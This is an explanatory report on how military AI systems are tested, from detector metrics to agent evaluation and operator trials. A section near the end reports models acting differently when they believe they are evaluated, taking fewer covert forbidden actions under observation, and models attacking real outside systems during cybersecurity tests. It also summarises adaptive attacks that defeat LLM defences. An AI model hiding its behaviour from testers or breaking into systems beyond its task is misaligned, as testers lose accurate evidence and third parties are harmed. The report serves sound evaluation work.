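Every bound of 3/n has a limit of this kind, because it applies to the average over the tested conditions, weighted by how often the testers sampled each one. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 lamp trials take place over snow, and ignore the correlation for the moment. With no misses, the bound on the overall miss rate is 0.1%. But only those 30 trials provide evidence about snow, so the miss rate there could still be nearly 10%.

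Suppose that only 1% of the missiles in a test came over snow, but they accounted for nearly all of the system's misses. This weakness would hardly matter if real missiles came in the same random mix, but an enemy who discovers it will wait for snow. The miss rate could then be almost a hundred times the figure in the test report, even though the report was correct and the system has not changed. Testing puts no upper limit on the miss rate in conditions that were never tried, such as a launch with the sun directly behind it, so the system might miss every missile in those conditions.

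The testers can plan for this by dividing the 3,000 trials equally among ten conditions. After 300 clean trials in each, the bound for any one condition is 1%. For 95% confidence about all ten at once, the bound rises to just under 1.8%. Letting an enemy choose among ten listed conditions therefore makes the guarantee nearly 18 times weaker, and a real enemy does not have to choose from the testers' list. A red team can look for conditions that nobody listed, and any weakness it finds is real. But if it finds none, no formula can convert that result into a bound, because the result depends on how clever the team was.

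Even without an enemy, systems are used in different conditions from those they were tested in. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability result from one environment to another. According to the National Academies study, learned systems in service are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data.

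### Eight assumptions about the system

All these calculations depend on testers knowing what counts as a trial, recognising failures, and testing the same system that will go into service. These conditions hold fairly well for the missile-warning system but not for an agentic system. To identify what established test methods assume about the system being tested, Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted the 240 practices in their review. They kept an assumption only if the description of a method stated or directly implied it. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They identified eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

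| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can stand for many | The agent makes up its plan as it goes, and similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides during the task which sources to read |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | The agent may gain tools, data feeds or helper agents after approval |
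| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents exchange free text, so no one can specify in advance what passes between them |
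| A person can supervise the system and intervene | The agent may act too fast and too unpredictably for a person to follow |

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another takes away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes might put both under "unit reassigned", examine only the first, and accept the second because the first was sound. Three thousand sensible moves of maintenance units would provide almost no evidence about the screening force. Sorting proposals by their consequences would be better, but the tester would have to think of those consequences beforehand. The possible combinations also multiply as new units join the force and the agent includes them in its proposals.

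In another scenario, an agent maintains the shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It looks for gaps and decides which radars, aircraft or allied networks to query. Suppose a tester runs it in good and bad weather to measure the effect of weather. If the agent also queries different sources in bad weather, the tester cannot easily tell whether the weather or the change of sources caused a difference in the results.

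When a naval watch changes, the incoming officer inherits the AI agent's picture of the situation, which mixes observations with the agent's own conclusions and doesn't label which are which. Those conclusions affect what the agent does next, but current practice doesn't call for a new test because the software hasn't changed. The navy could restore the tested configuration by erasing the agent's memory, but it adopted the agent partly to provide continuity between watches. It therefore needs a way to decide when earlier test results no longer apply.

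An agent's memory also makes it harder to count independent trials. If testers erase the memory after every trial, the trials are closer to independent, but they only show how the agent performs when it is first deployed. If testers keep the memory, each trial depends on the earlier ones, and the design effect could be so large that a month of testing counts as a single trial. Testers can avoid both problems by running many separate copies for a month each, which is possible in simulation but expensive elsewhere.

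Richard and colleagues also found no established criterion for telling a justified change of priorities from a misreading of the commander's intent. When judges cannot agree on whether the agent failed, testers cannot count failures or apply the formula.

Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt as evidence that testing parts separately can mislead. An attacker who used two AI models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. This shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe together, although the attacker combined them deliberately and the experiment did not test a military system of cooperating agents. Testing the whole system is also difficult. Their review cites work on ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the ordinary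 variation between runs. Testers would need many more runs to distinguish such an effect from chance.

On supervision the review goes no further than identifying the assumption, because evidence about it has to come from trials with people.

### How much the review establishes

Richard and colleagues tested no system. They reasoned from the general properties of agents and published descriptions of test methods, and most of the literature they used predates the use of agents in the field. They drew their interviewees from their own contacts. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The review therefore supports the conclusion that published methods alone do not justify inferring an agent's behaviour in service from its test results, but it does not establish that any particular agent is unsafe.

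It also cannot measure how large the effects are. An agent's memory might change its behaviour a great deal in a month, or hardly at all. Some of the eight assumptions also fail for human staff officers, who remember, reinterpret orders and give different advice on different days. No army certifies its officers with 3,000 independent trials, but armies have long experience of how officers go wrong. Two officers also seldom make exactly the same mistake at the same moment, whereas a thousand copies of one agent might.

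### What narrower claims can achieve

A defender of testing can answer that nobody needs to prove that a system works everywhere. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says of software in general that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. Richard and colleagues largely agree. They think that the public record cannot support a broad claim about an agent, but that ten narrower claims could become supportable as methods mature.

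Narrowing a claim can reduce the range of conditions enough for testers to sample all of them properly. The air force might claim only that the missile-warning system works over desert in daylight, and run all 2,995 trials in those conditions. Narrowing can also replace a statistical claim with a rule that software enforces. Testers may never be able to show that an agent asks for approval in 999 cases out of 1,000, but a short conventional program can block any order that lacks a recorded approval, and engineers know how to check such a program.

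Careful testing could provide most of what an official needs to know before approving an AI agent for routine work. If the agent fills in supply requests from a fixed set of forms, for example, the conditions are easy to describe, trials cost little and a clerk can spot an error.

The answer is weaker for targeting and command. Each narrow claim needs its own trials, so showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten conditions takes nearly 30,000 trials. Many of the methods that Richard and colleagues propose for agents are also recent research that nobody has validated in military command. A rule about approvals also does not improve the advice behind the order.

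The enemy is a bigger obstacle to testing than the cost. Makers of autonomous cars can define a car's operating envelope by road type, weather and speed, and can program the car not to drive outside it. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions of military command are much harder to specify in advance, because an adversary is contesting them. The air force can keep its helicopters away from snow in peacetime but may have to send them there in a war. Whoever gives that order accepts a risk that the tests did not measure.

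## Laboratory tests of models and agents

Laboratory testers can try a model in far more conditions than any flight programme could afford, provided they have images of those conditions or can simulate them. Running a stored image through a model costs almost nothing, whereas flying a helicopter over snow to test one sensor is expensive. Testers can also repeat exactly the same test after every update.

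Under the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers, testers check the data first, then the model, then the system that contains it, and finally track the system in service. *Testing and Evaluation*, a web page the department's central AI office published under its old name, CDAO, lists four frameworks, covering models, integrated systems, human users and operations. The office also asks project teams whether their performance measures suit both the task and the operational context. An evaluation of the vehicle detector from the first section would start with that question.

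### Measures and test data

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. But in the desert, where one tile in a hundred holds a vehicle, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. Precision and recall are more informative, and developers often combine them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 90% recall and 60% precision has the same F1 score, 72%, as one with 60% recall and 90% precision. An analyst who checks every alarm would probably want the first detector, while a commander who sends a patrol after each alarm might prefer the second. The Department of Defense warns that for most real missions the difference between two such models matters to decision makers, and that using the wrong measure can do more harm than using none. Its guidebook also tells testers to find out which measure the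 developer's training process optimised, because the model learned to do well only on that measure.

The detector gives each tile a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more vehicles but also raises more false alarms. Testers can plot this trade-off and let the analysts choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they can handle. Testers should fix the threshold before they open the final test set, or they will be tempted to pick the one that gives the best result.

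Developers typically set aside 10% to 30% of their images for testing, and government testers need their own separate set. Two frames that a drone took a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the detector can score well by memorizing training images. Developers can avoid this by splitting the images by flight and location. The labels also need checking, since a perfect detector would score only 97% if 3% of the labels were wrong.

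Textbooks recommend test data that resembles the data the system will process in service. The Department of Defense points out that such data can be counterproductive when the mission depends on rare events. If only one image tile in a thousand shows a missile launcher, a representative set of 2,000 tiles would contain about two launchers. Testers can collect 300 tiles that show launchers, then reweight the results to estimate performance at the launchers' normal frequency.

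Military services cannot always share these test sets. Courtney notes that the services label data differently, so testers may have to reformat their own images before checking another service's model. Each service also decides what sample sizes and attack tests are sufficient, and none has to accept another's results.

### Results by condition

Suppose the drone carries a colour camera and an infrared camera, and the testers run the detector on 1,000 new tiles that contain vehicles. Around dusk, a vehicle and the ground may be almost the same temperature, so the vehicle barely stands out in infrared.

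| Camera and time | Vehicles | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, daytime | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Colour, dusk | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Infrared, daytime | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| Infrared, dusk | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The failure is not visible in the average recall of 90%, and it would not be visible in separate results for each camera and each time of day. Recall is 80% for all infrared images and 78% for all images at dusk, and neither figure looks alarming. The failure appears only in the results for infrared images taken at dusk. Fifty tiles are too few to measure recall in this condition precisely, but enough to show that it is very probably below 45%.

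Testers cannot collect images for every combination of sensor and conditions. Three sensors, five kinds of weather, six terrains and three altitudes already make 270 combinations. Testers have to choose which ones to collect, with advice from people who know the sensors and the enemy, and simulate some of the rest.

### Corrupted images and attacks

Testers can simulate a condition by altering real images. Kitware, a software company, built the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) for this purpose as part of the central AI office's test infrastructure programme. A tester might take 1,000 clear images, add haze in ten steps and measure recall at each step. If recall falls below the required 70% at the sixth step, the operating envelope has to end before that level of haze. NRTK's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* shows how to run this kind of test on an aerial object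 detector.

The altered images have to resemble what the camera would record. According to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, general-purpose image distortions leave out effects that depend on the physics of a particular sensor. Testers therefore still need some real images taken in haze to check that the detector does about as badly on them as on the simulated ones.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four detectors on civilian photographs and found that their performance fell steadily as the images were more severely corrupted. If military detectors behave the same way, testers can measure performance at several levels of haze and reasonably estimate it for the levels in between. But these results are averages over thousands of images, and an average can decline smoothly even if a detector suddenly stops detecting a particular kind of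 vehicle.

Deliberate attacks need separate tests, because an attacker looks for the worst input instead of a typical one. With full access to the model, a tester can calculate which small changes to an image would reduce the detector's score most. Without full access, the tester can submit many variants and keep the ones that work. Either method might produce a pattern for a tarpaulin. The testers paste the pattern onto vehicles in the test images, then print it and photograph it outdoors, because a pattern that works on a screen may fail in sunlight. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists software for this work, including Armory, a testbed for comparing attacks and defences, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

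### Confidence scores

Many detectors attach a confidence to each alarm. With a well-calibrated detector, about 90% of the alarms at 90% confidence are correct. Testers group the alarms by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 alarms in a test. It assigns 95% confidence to 600 of them, and 96% of those are correct. It assigns 80% confidence to another 300, of which 70% are correct, and 60% confidence to the last 100, of which 40% are correct. Weighting each gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the alarms gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 percentage points. This average is much smaller than the detector's 20-point overconfidence about its most doubtful alarms, for which an analyst most needs a reliable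 figure.

Calibration can also fail when the detector moves to a new place. The detector's precision fell sharply in the desert because vehicles are rarer there, but its confidence scores would stay as high as before. If vehicles and empty ground each look to the detector as they did in the test, engineers can correct the scores by scaling the odds. The odds that a tile holds a vehicle were 1 to 1 in the test and are 1 to 99 in the desert, so engineers divide the odds for each score by 99. An alarm at 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, then drops to even odds. Engineers need to know how common vehicles are to make this correction, and in a war the enemy tries to conceal that.

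### Scoring an agent

The first release of the Department of Defense's guidebook leaves generative AI testing to later editions. Some of its principles still apply to agents, especially the advice to check whether a system made its decisions for the right reasons or just got lucky.

Suppose testers ask a targeting agent for options against a missile launcher beside a clinic. They build copies of the databases it would use and record the clinic in only one of them. The agent recommends waiting, which is the answer they wanted. But the record of its actions shows that it never opened the database that lists the clinic, and that it recommended waiting because the nearest aircraft was short of fuel. If the testers scored only the answer, the agent would pass, even though it might have recommended a strike if the aircraft had had enough fuel.

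For Richard and colleagues, the behaviour to test is the agent's whole trajectory, meaning its sequence of searches, tool uses and handovers to other agents. Good staff officers work in different ways, so testers should not insist on one correct sequence from an agent either. Testers can instead list a few required actions, such as checking for protected buildings, and a few prohibited ones, such as using a database without permission.

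When nobody can specify the right answer, testers can still check how answers change when the inputs do, a technique called metamorphic testing. Putting the same intelligence reports in a different order should leave the options an agent proposes much the same, while moving a clinic in the scenario ten kilometres away should change them. Failing either check would reveal a fault, but an agent could pass both and still give bad advice.

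Testers also have to run each task several times, because an agent can act differently on identical inputs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of all runs over 100 tasks. It might always succeed at 90 tasks and always fail at the other ten. The unit could then avoid using it for those ten. Or it might succeed 90% of the time at every task, in which case it could fail at any of them and the chance of eight successes in a row is only 43%. Testers cannot tell these two cases apart by running each task once.

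### AI judges

Running a hundred tasks ten times each produces 1,000 transcripts, some of them hundreds of pages long. Testers increasingly have another AI model read the transcripts and mark each run as a success or failure. This makes large tests practical, but the judging model also makes mistakes.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared 12 AI judges with expert reviews of 1,302 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites. No judge was best on every set of tasks. When a judge marked a run as successful, it was right about 70% of the time at best. Newer models may well be better judges, but the study covered ordinary web tasks, and military tasks could be harder to judge. A test team therefore has to measure its own judge's accuracy on records that its experts have marked.

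It can then correct for the judge's errors. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs are failures, and the judge catches 95% of failures but also flags 5% of good runs. It will flag 19 failures and 49 good runs, 68 in all, so the failure rate will appear to be 6.8%. The correction is:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 2%, the true rate. If the team had measured the false-alarm rate as 6% instead of 5%, the result would be 0.9%, less than half the true rate. When failures are rare, the correction therefore depends on measuring the judge's error rates accurately. People should read every transcript that the judge flags and a random sample of the others. The judge should preferably be a different model from the agent, since the same model might make the same errors of interpretation.

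### The evaluation harness

If programme offices built all these tests separately, each would have to repeat the work for every new model. On 11 March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a shared way to test models, called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, 2026). A harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, records what it does and scores the results. The government wants one that works with any vendor's system, on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection.

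The test harness the Pentagon sought would have to simulate failing networks, launch automated attacks and let human experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The Pentagon's announcement also required the harness to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*).

The agencies asked separately for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. Vendors would have to explain how they would turn a mission into measurable tasks, decide what counts as a good score and prevent developers from gaming the test. According to ExecutiveGov, vendors would also set baselines using open models, whose weights anyone can download. The baselines would show whether a model that scores 80% is much better than a free one, which might score 79%.

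Companies had until 24 March to respond. The government does not appear to have announced a winner or released any results. Classified work may be under way, so outsiders cannot tell whether the harness exists.

Such a tool would help a department that wants to give users the newest models within 30 days, because testers could run the same tests on each release overnight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes a similar case for shared benchmarks across defence testing. Writing good tasks is harder than running them. Repeating a poor benchmark does not improve it, and a poor standard benchmark would give every programme that used it the same blind spot.

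Keeping test questions secret also matters, because a model may have seen published ones during training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, is addressing this with a platform that grades models in selected areas on data available only through the evaluation (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Defence testers could do the same, but they would need to replace their questions as models and missions change.

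### Red-teaming exercises

Benchmarks contain only the problems that their writers thought of, so defence organisations also ask people to try to make systems fail. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an exercise in which engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days training a detector to recognise Marines walking. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector detected none of them. It had learned what walking people look like, so it missed even the box, which a human sentry would have spotted. An automated search for pixel changes that cause errors would probably not have found tactics such as somersaulting.

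In January 2025, the central AI office announced the results of a larger exercise, run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and military health agencies. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, which the office planned to turn into benchmark data for assessing future products. The participants were trying to cause failures, so the number is not a failure rate, and the announcement did not break the findings down by severity. The exercise did show that staff who know the work can produce many test cases quickly.

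Red teams also need time to adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A contractor's report that standard attacks failed is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand an enemy who can study it for months.

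### Models that misjudge or recognise a test

Unlike an image detector, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, for example from an implausible scenario or a suspiciously tidy database. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Those models are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to do worse.

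*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they believed they were being evaluated. A good test result may therefore reflect only how a model behaves under observation. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, replay records of real work and look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning. However, a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and none of these methods rules that out.

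A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation can be more dangerous than one that makes the opposite mistake. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

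The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. During a test with internet access on and some safeguards off, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm. In its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which makes it harder to attribute such attacks entirely to confusion.

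Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the replays but more often mentioned that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could reflect better judgement or better recognition of tests, and the rate alone does not show which. Richard and colleagues see the failures that AI companies disclosed in July as a sign that testing practice is still largely ad hoc.

This lesson is especially relevant to military testers, who may give an agent access to weapons data or command networks. They should cut every real connection that the test does not need and have someone outside the test team confirm it. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation does not replace these steps and may make it less careful.

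### What a vendor keeps hidden

All these tests require testers to at least be able to feed inputs to the model and record its outputs. The Department of Defense acknowledges that this isn't possible for some systems. If a contractor seals the detector inside a drone, the testers may see only what appears on the operator's screen. If the drone then misses a vehicle, the cause could be the model, the camera or the software that filters alarms. For such cases, the guidebook recommends making heavy use of simulation to test the whole system for failures typical of learned models, such as large reactions to small changes.

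Even when testers can query a model freely, they usually cannot see its training data, so they cannot check whether the data includes their test images or whether anyone tampered with it. If a language model runs on the vendor's computers, they also may not see the instructions and filters the vendor has added. The vendor might also update the model between the test and the mission.

A contract can solve much of this if the programme office negotiates it early. The office can ask for:

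- the right to query the model separately from the rest of the system
- access to the training data, or at least a data card describing its sources, labels and known gaps
- a model card stating the model's purpose and known weaknesses
- logs of inputs, outputs and tool use, in testing and in service
- a fixed version, with notice before any change and time to test it again
- the right to run the software in government simulations.

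Courtney also recommends an "AI Bill of Materials", a standard list of a system's components.

Vendors have good reasons to resist some of these terms. Training data can be a company's most valuable asset, and a small firm may fear that the government will pass it to a competitor. The Department of Defense suggests inviting bids with different levels of disclosure and having testers estimate how much time and money each level would save. A vendor could then keep its data secret and charge less, but the programme office would know how much extra testing this would require.

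## Trials with operators in realistic conditions

Testers cannot learn how tired soldiers will use a model by examining the model alone, even if a contract gives them full access to it. Suppose an army is buying a tool that recommends artillery targets to a headquarters cell of five people. In the laboratory, 90% of its recommendations are sound. In an exercise, the opposing force jams the data link, so the tool uses data that is 20 minutes old and recommends shelling an empty field. The opposing force also puts out inflatable rocket launchers, and the tool recommends those as targets too. The cell may catch both mistakes or be too busy to notice them.

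An operational trial can also reveal how a tool changes the work around it, which the model's laboratory score doesn't measure. Suppose the cell used to send ten targets an hour to a military lawyer, who needs five minutes for each, and the tool raises that to 40. The lawyer can still review only 12 an hour, so either a queue forms or the reviews get shorter. Analysts may also stop radioing the drone crew to confirm a position because the screen already shows one.

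### Designing a trial

Testers need to know how well the cell performs without the tool before they can interpret a result such as 80% of targets handled correctly with it. If 12 crews are available, each could play two scenarios of similar difficulty, one with the tool and one without, and half the crews would use the tool first. Crews improve with practice, so if every crew used the tool second, the effect of practice would look like a benefit of the tool. The testers should also vary which scenario crews play with the tool, in case one is easier than they thought.

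It also helps to score the tool's unreviewed first choices. Otherwise testers cannot tell whether the crews corrected the tool or simply approved what it gave them.

Conditions should vary as they would in war. The link can be working or jammed, decoys present or absent, and the period slow or busy, which gives eight combinations that testers can spread over the runs. Extra crews provide more information than extra decisions per crew, just as extra sorties provided more than extra passes in the missile-warning test. If 12 crews make 50 decisions each, and decisions by the same crew have a correlation of 0.1, the 600 decisions provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones.

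Testers should write down the main measure and the pass mark before the first run. If they compare crews on 20 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the tool has no effect. A reasonable main measure here would be the share of targets a crew handles correctly within ten minutes, with a separate limit on approved attacks against protected buildings. The people who judge the crews' plans should not know which crews had the tool.

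### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas on AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. It calls the series DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and a team of military coders built the tools during the experiments, and battle managers tried them in simulated combat.

In the first experiment, crews played one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The second also compared people alone with people using AI (Department of War, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The third included British and Canadian operators, and Henley (2026) reported its results in *Human-machine teaming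 in battle management*.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permissible | 7 times faster with the tools | Tools made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 16 times faster | Tools made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole course of action | Up to 90% less time | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

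All these figures come from the Air Force team that led the experiments. Specialists from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured the operators' performance and workload in the second experiment, but the laboratory was a partner in the series. The official announcement gave no workload figures, and no independent tester appears to have published an assessment.

The gain in speed is probably real, since practice alone is unlikely to make a crew seven times faster, but its size is less certain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave the sixteenfold figure for DASH 2 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight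 seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make the software about 120 times faster. The two figures may measure different things.

Claude was also more cautious about quality. Many of the options were not completely viable, and he gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Also in DASH 2, one vendor's tool had a validity rate of about 70%, which Ohlund thought a single fix would have raised above 90%. At a 70% validity rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000. The tools ranked their answers, so an operator might read only the top three, and the validity of those three would then matter much more than the total.

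In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution about the seemingly decisive DASH 3 result. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship. Operators used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the 97% tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text for its software. Human controllers also added the weather by hand. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use, and in his team's model, planning a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

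Comparing the best tool with typical human performance also favours the tool. Suppose seven tools all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is tested on 20 problems. Luck alone would raise the best score to about 90%. The Air Force could check for this by retesting the winner on new problems without its developers present.

A more serious gap is that the published quality figures measure what the tools produced, not what the crews decided after reading it, which is the result a commander would most want to see. A crew might have corrected the output of a tool that scored 70% into a plan that would score 95%, or it might have approved the tool's errors.

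The Air Force designed the sprints to develop software, and some features that suit that purpose make them weak as operational tests. In DASH 1 the crews always used the tools second. In DASH 2 vendors sat beside the operators and changed their software in response to comments, so the operators knew the tools much better than an ordinary squadron would.

A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, chained three kinds of tool, so that each used the output of the one before and could compound its mistakes. Henley reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one captain estimated a crew could do five or six taskings with the tools in the time one had taken a week earlier. That is one user's impression, and the comparison includes a week of practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under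 way and that early trends resembled the previous results.

The next DASH, in July 2026, again compared runs with and without the tools. The organisers also changed the rules of engagement partway through, which is a good test of whether software and crew can adapt. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no performance figures. It reports that vendors could see measurements of each run immediately, which helps them improve a tool but also lets them tune it to the scoring.

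### Maven

The Maven Smart System has far more users than any DASH prototype. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Yet its best-known public result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises held several years ago in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Soldiers practised the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, beginning with simulations and ending with live rounds.

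*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team studied how the Army built the system by interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors and watching one development exercise. The team did not set out to test the system.

The hundredfold saving in staff therefore compares two different situations. The 2003 cell worked in a real war with older satellites and networks, and some of its staff may have done work that the exercise did not require. Even if Maven's AI had contributed nothing, easier access to satellite images would have greatly reduced the staff needed. A second cell of 20 people, with the same data and screens but the image recognition switched off, would have separated the effect of the AI from that of easier access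 to images.

The corps also gave figures for recognition, which Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). The corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose figure fell below 30% in snow. These are old results from a user, and the models have changed since, but they show that a cell can work much faster with a tool that recognises tanks less reliably than its soldiers do.

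Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. This is good evidence for putting engineers close to users, but it doesn't show how many failures the soldiers missed. More recent exercises have tested other parts of the system. The Department of War reported that in Scarlet Dragon 26-1, an artillery unit received Maven data while it practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft. No independent test report on Maven appears to be public, though classified ones may exist.

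### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified to let experimental software fly it. Its AI trials are now history, but the testers were unusually careful about moving from simulation to flight. In 2020, an AI pilot with perfect information about its opponent's position beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight run by DARPA. DARPA and the Air Force then put AI pilots into the X-62A, with human safety pilots who could switch them off.

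DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September 2023 the AI flew against a crewed F-16, first defensively and then nose to nose, and came within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

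This was strong evidence that such flights were possible, but it showed little about how often they would go wrong. Even if all 21 flights had been identical trials, completing them without a safety pilot taking over would only have put the chance of a takeover below about 13% per flight. The trials were not identical, because the software kept changing. The testers also learned little about how quickly a safety pilot would react in a dogfight, since no safety pilot had to intervene in one. The flights did help developers check their simulations. In July 2023, while the flights were still under way, the Air Force Research Laboratory flew an XQ-58A drone with algorithms that had been refined partly on the X-62A, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*.

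### The operator as a safeguard

Unlike the safety pilots on the X-62A, who had one job and were trained for it, a staff officer who approves recommendations has many jobs. Experiments give good reason to doubt that this officer's approval, which officials often present as the main safeguard, always works.

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's advice instead of checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

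Professionals are also susceptible. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. All the pilots who received it shut down the engine, though the other indicators were normal. Both experiments are old, and neither involved a language model. Modern tools also give reasons for their advice. Operators at DASH 2 found that this increased their confidence, but that does not show that it made their decisions more accurate.

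An operator may also lose track of the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. People who had kept part of the decision did better. Testers can measure a crew's awareness of the situation by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking where the nearest friendly unit is.

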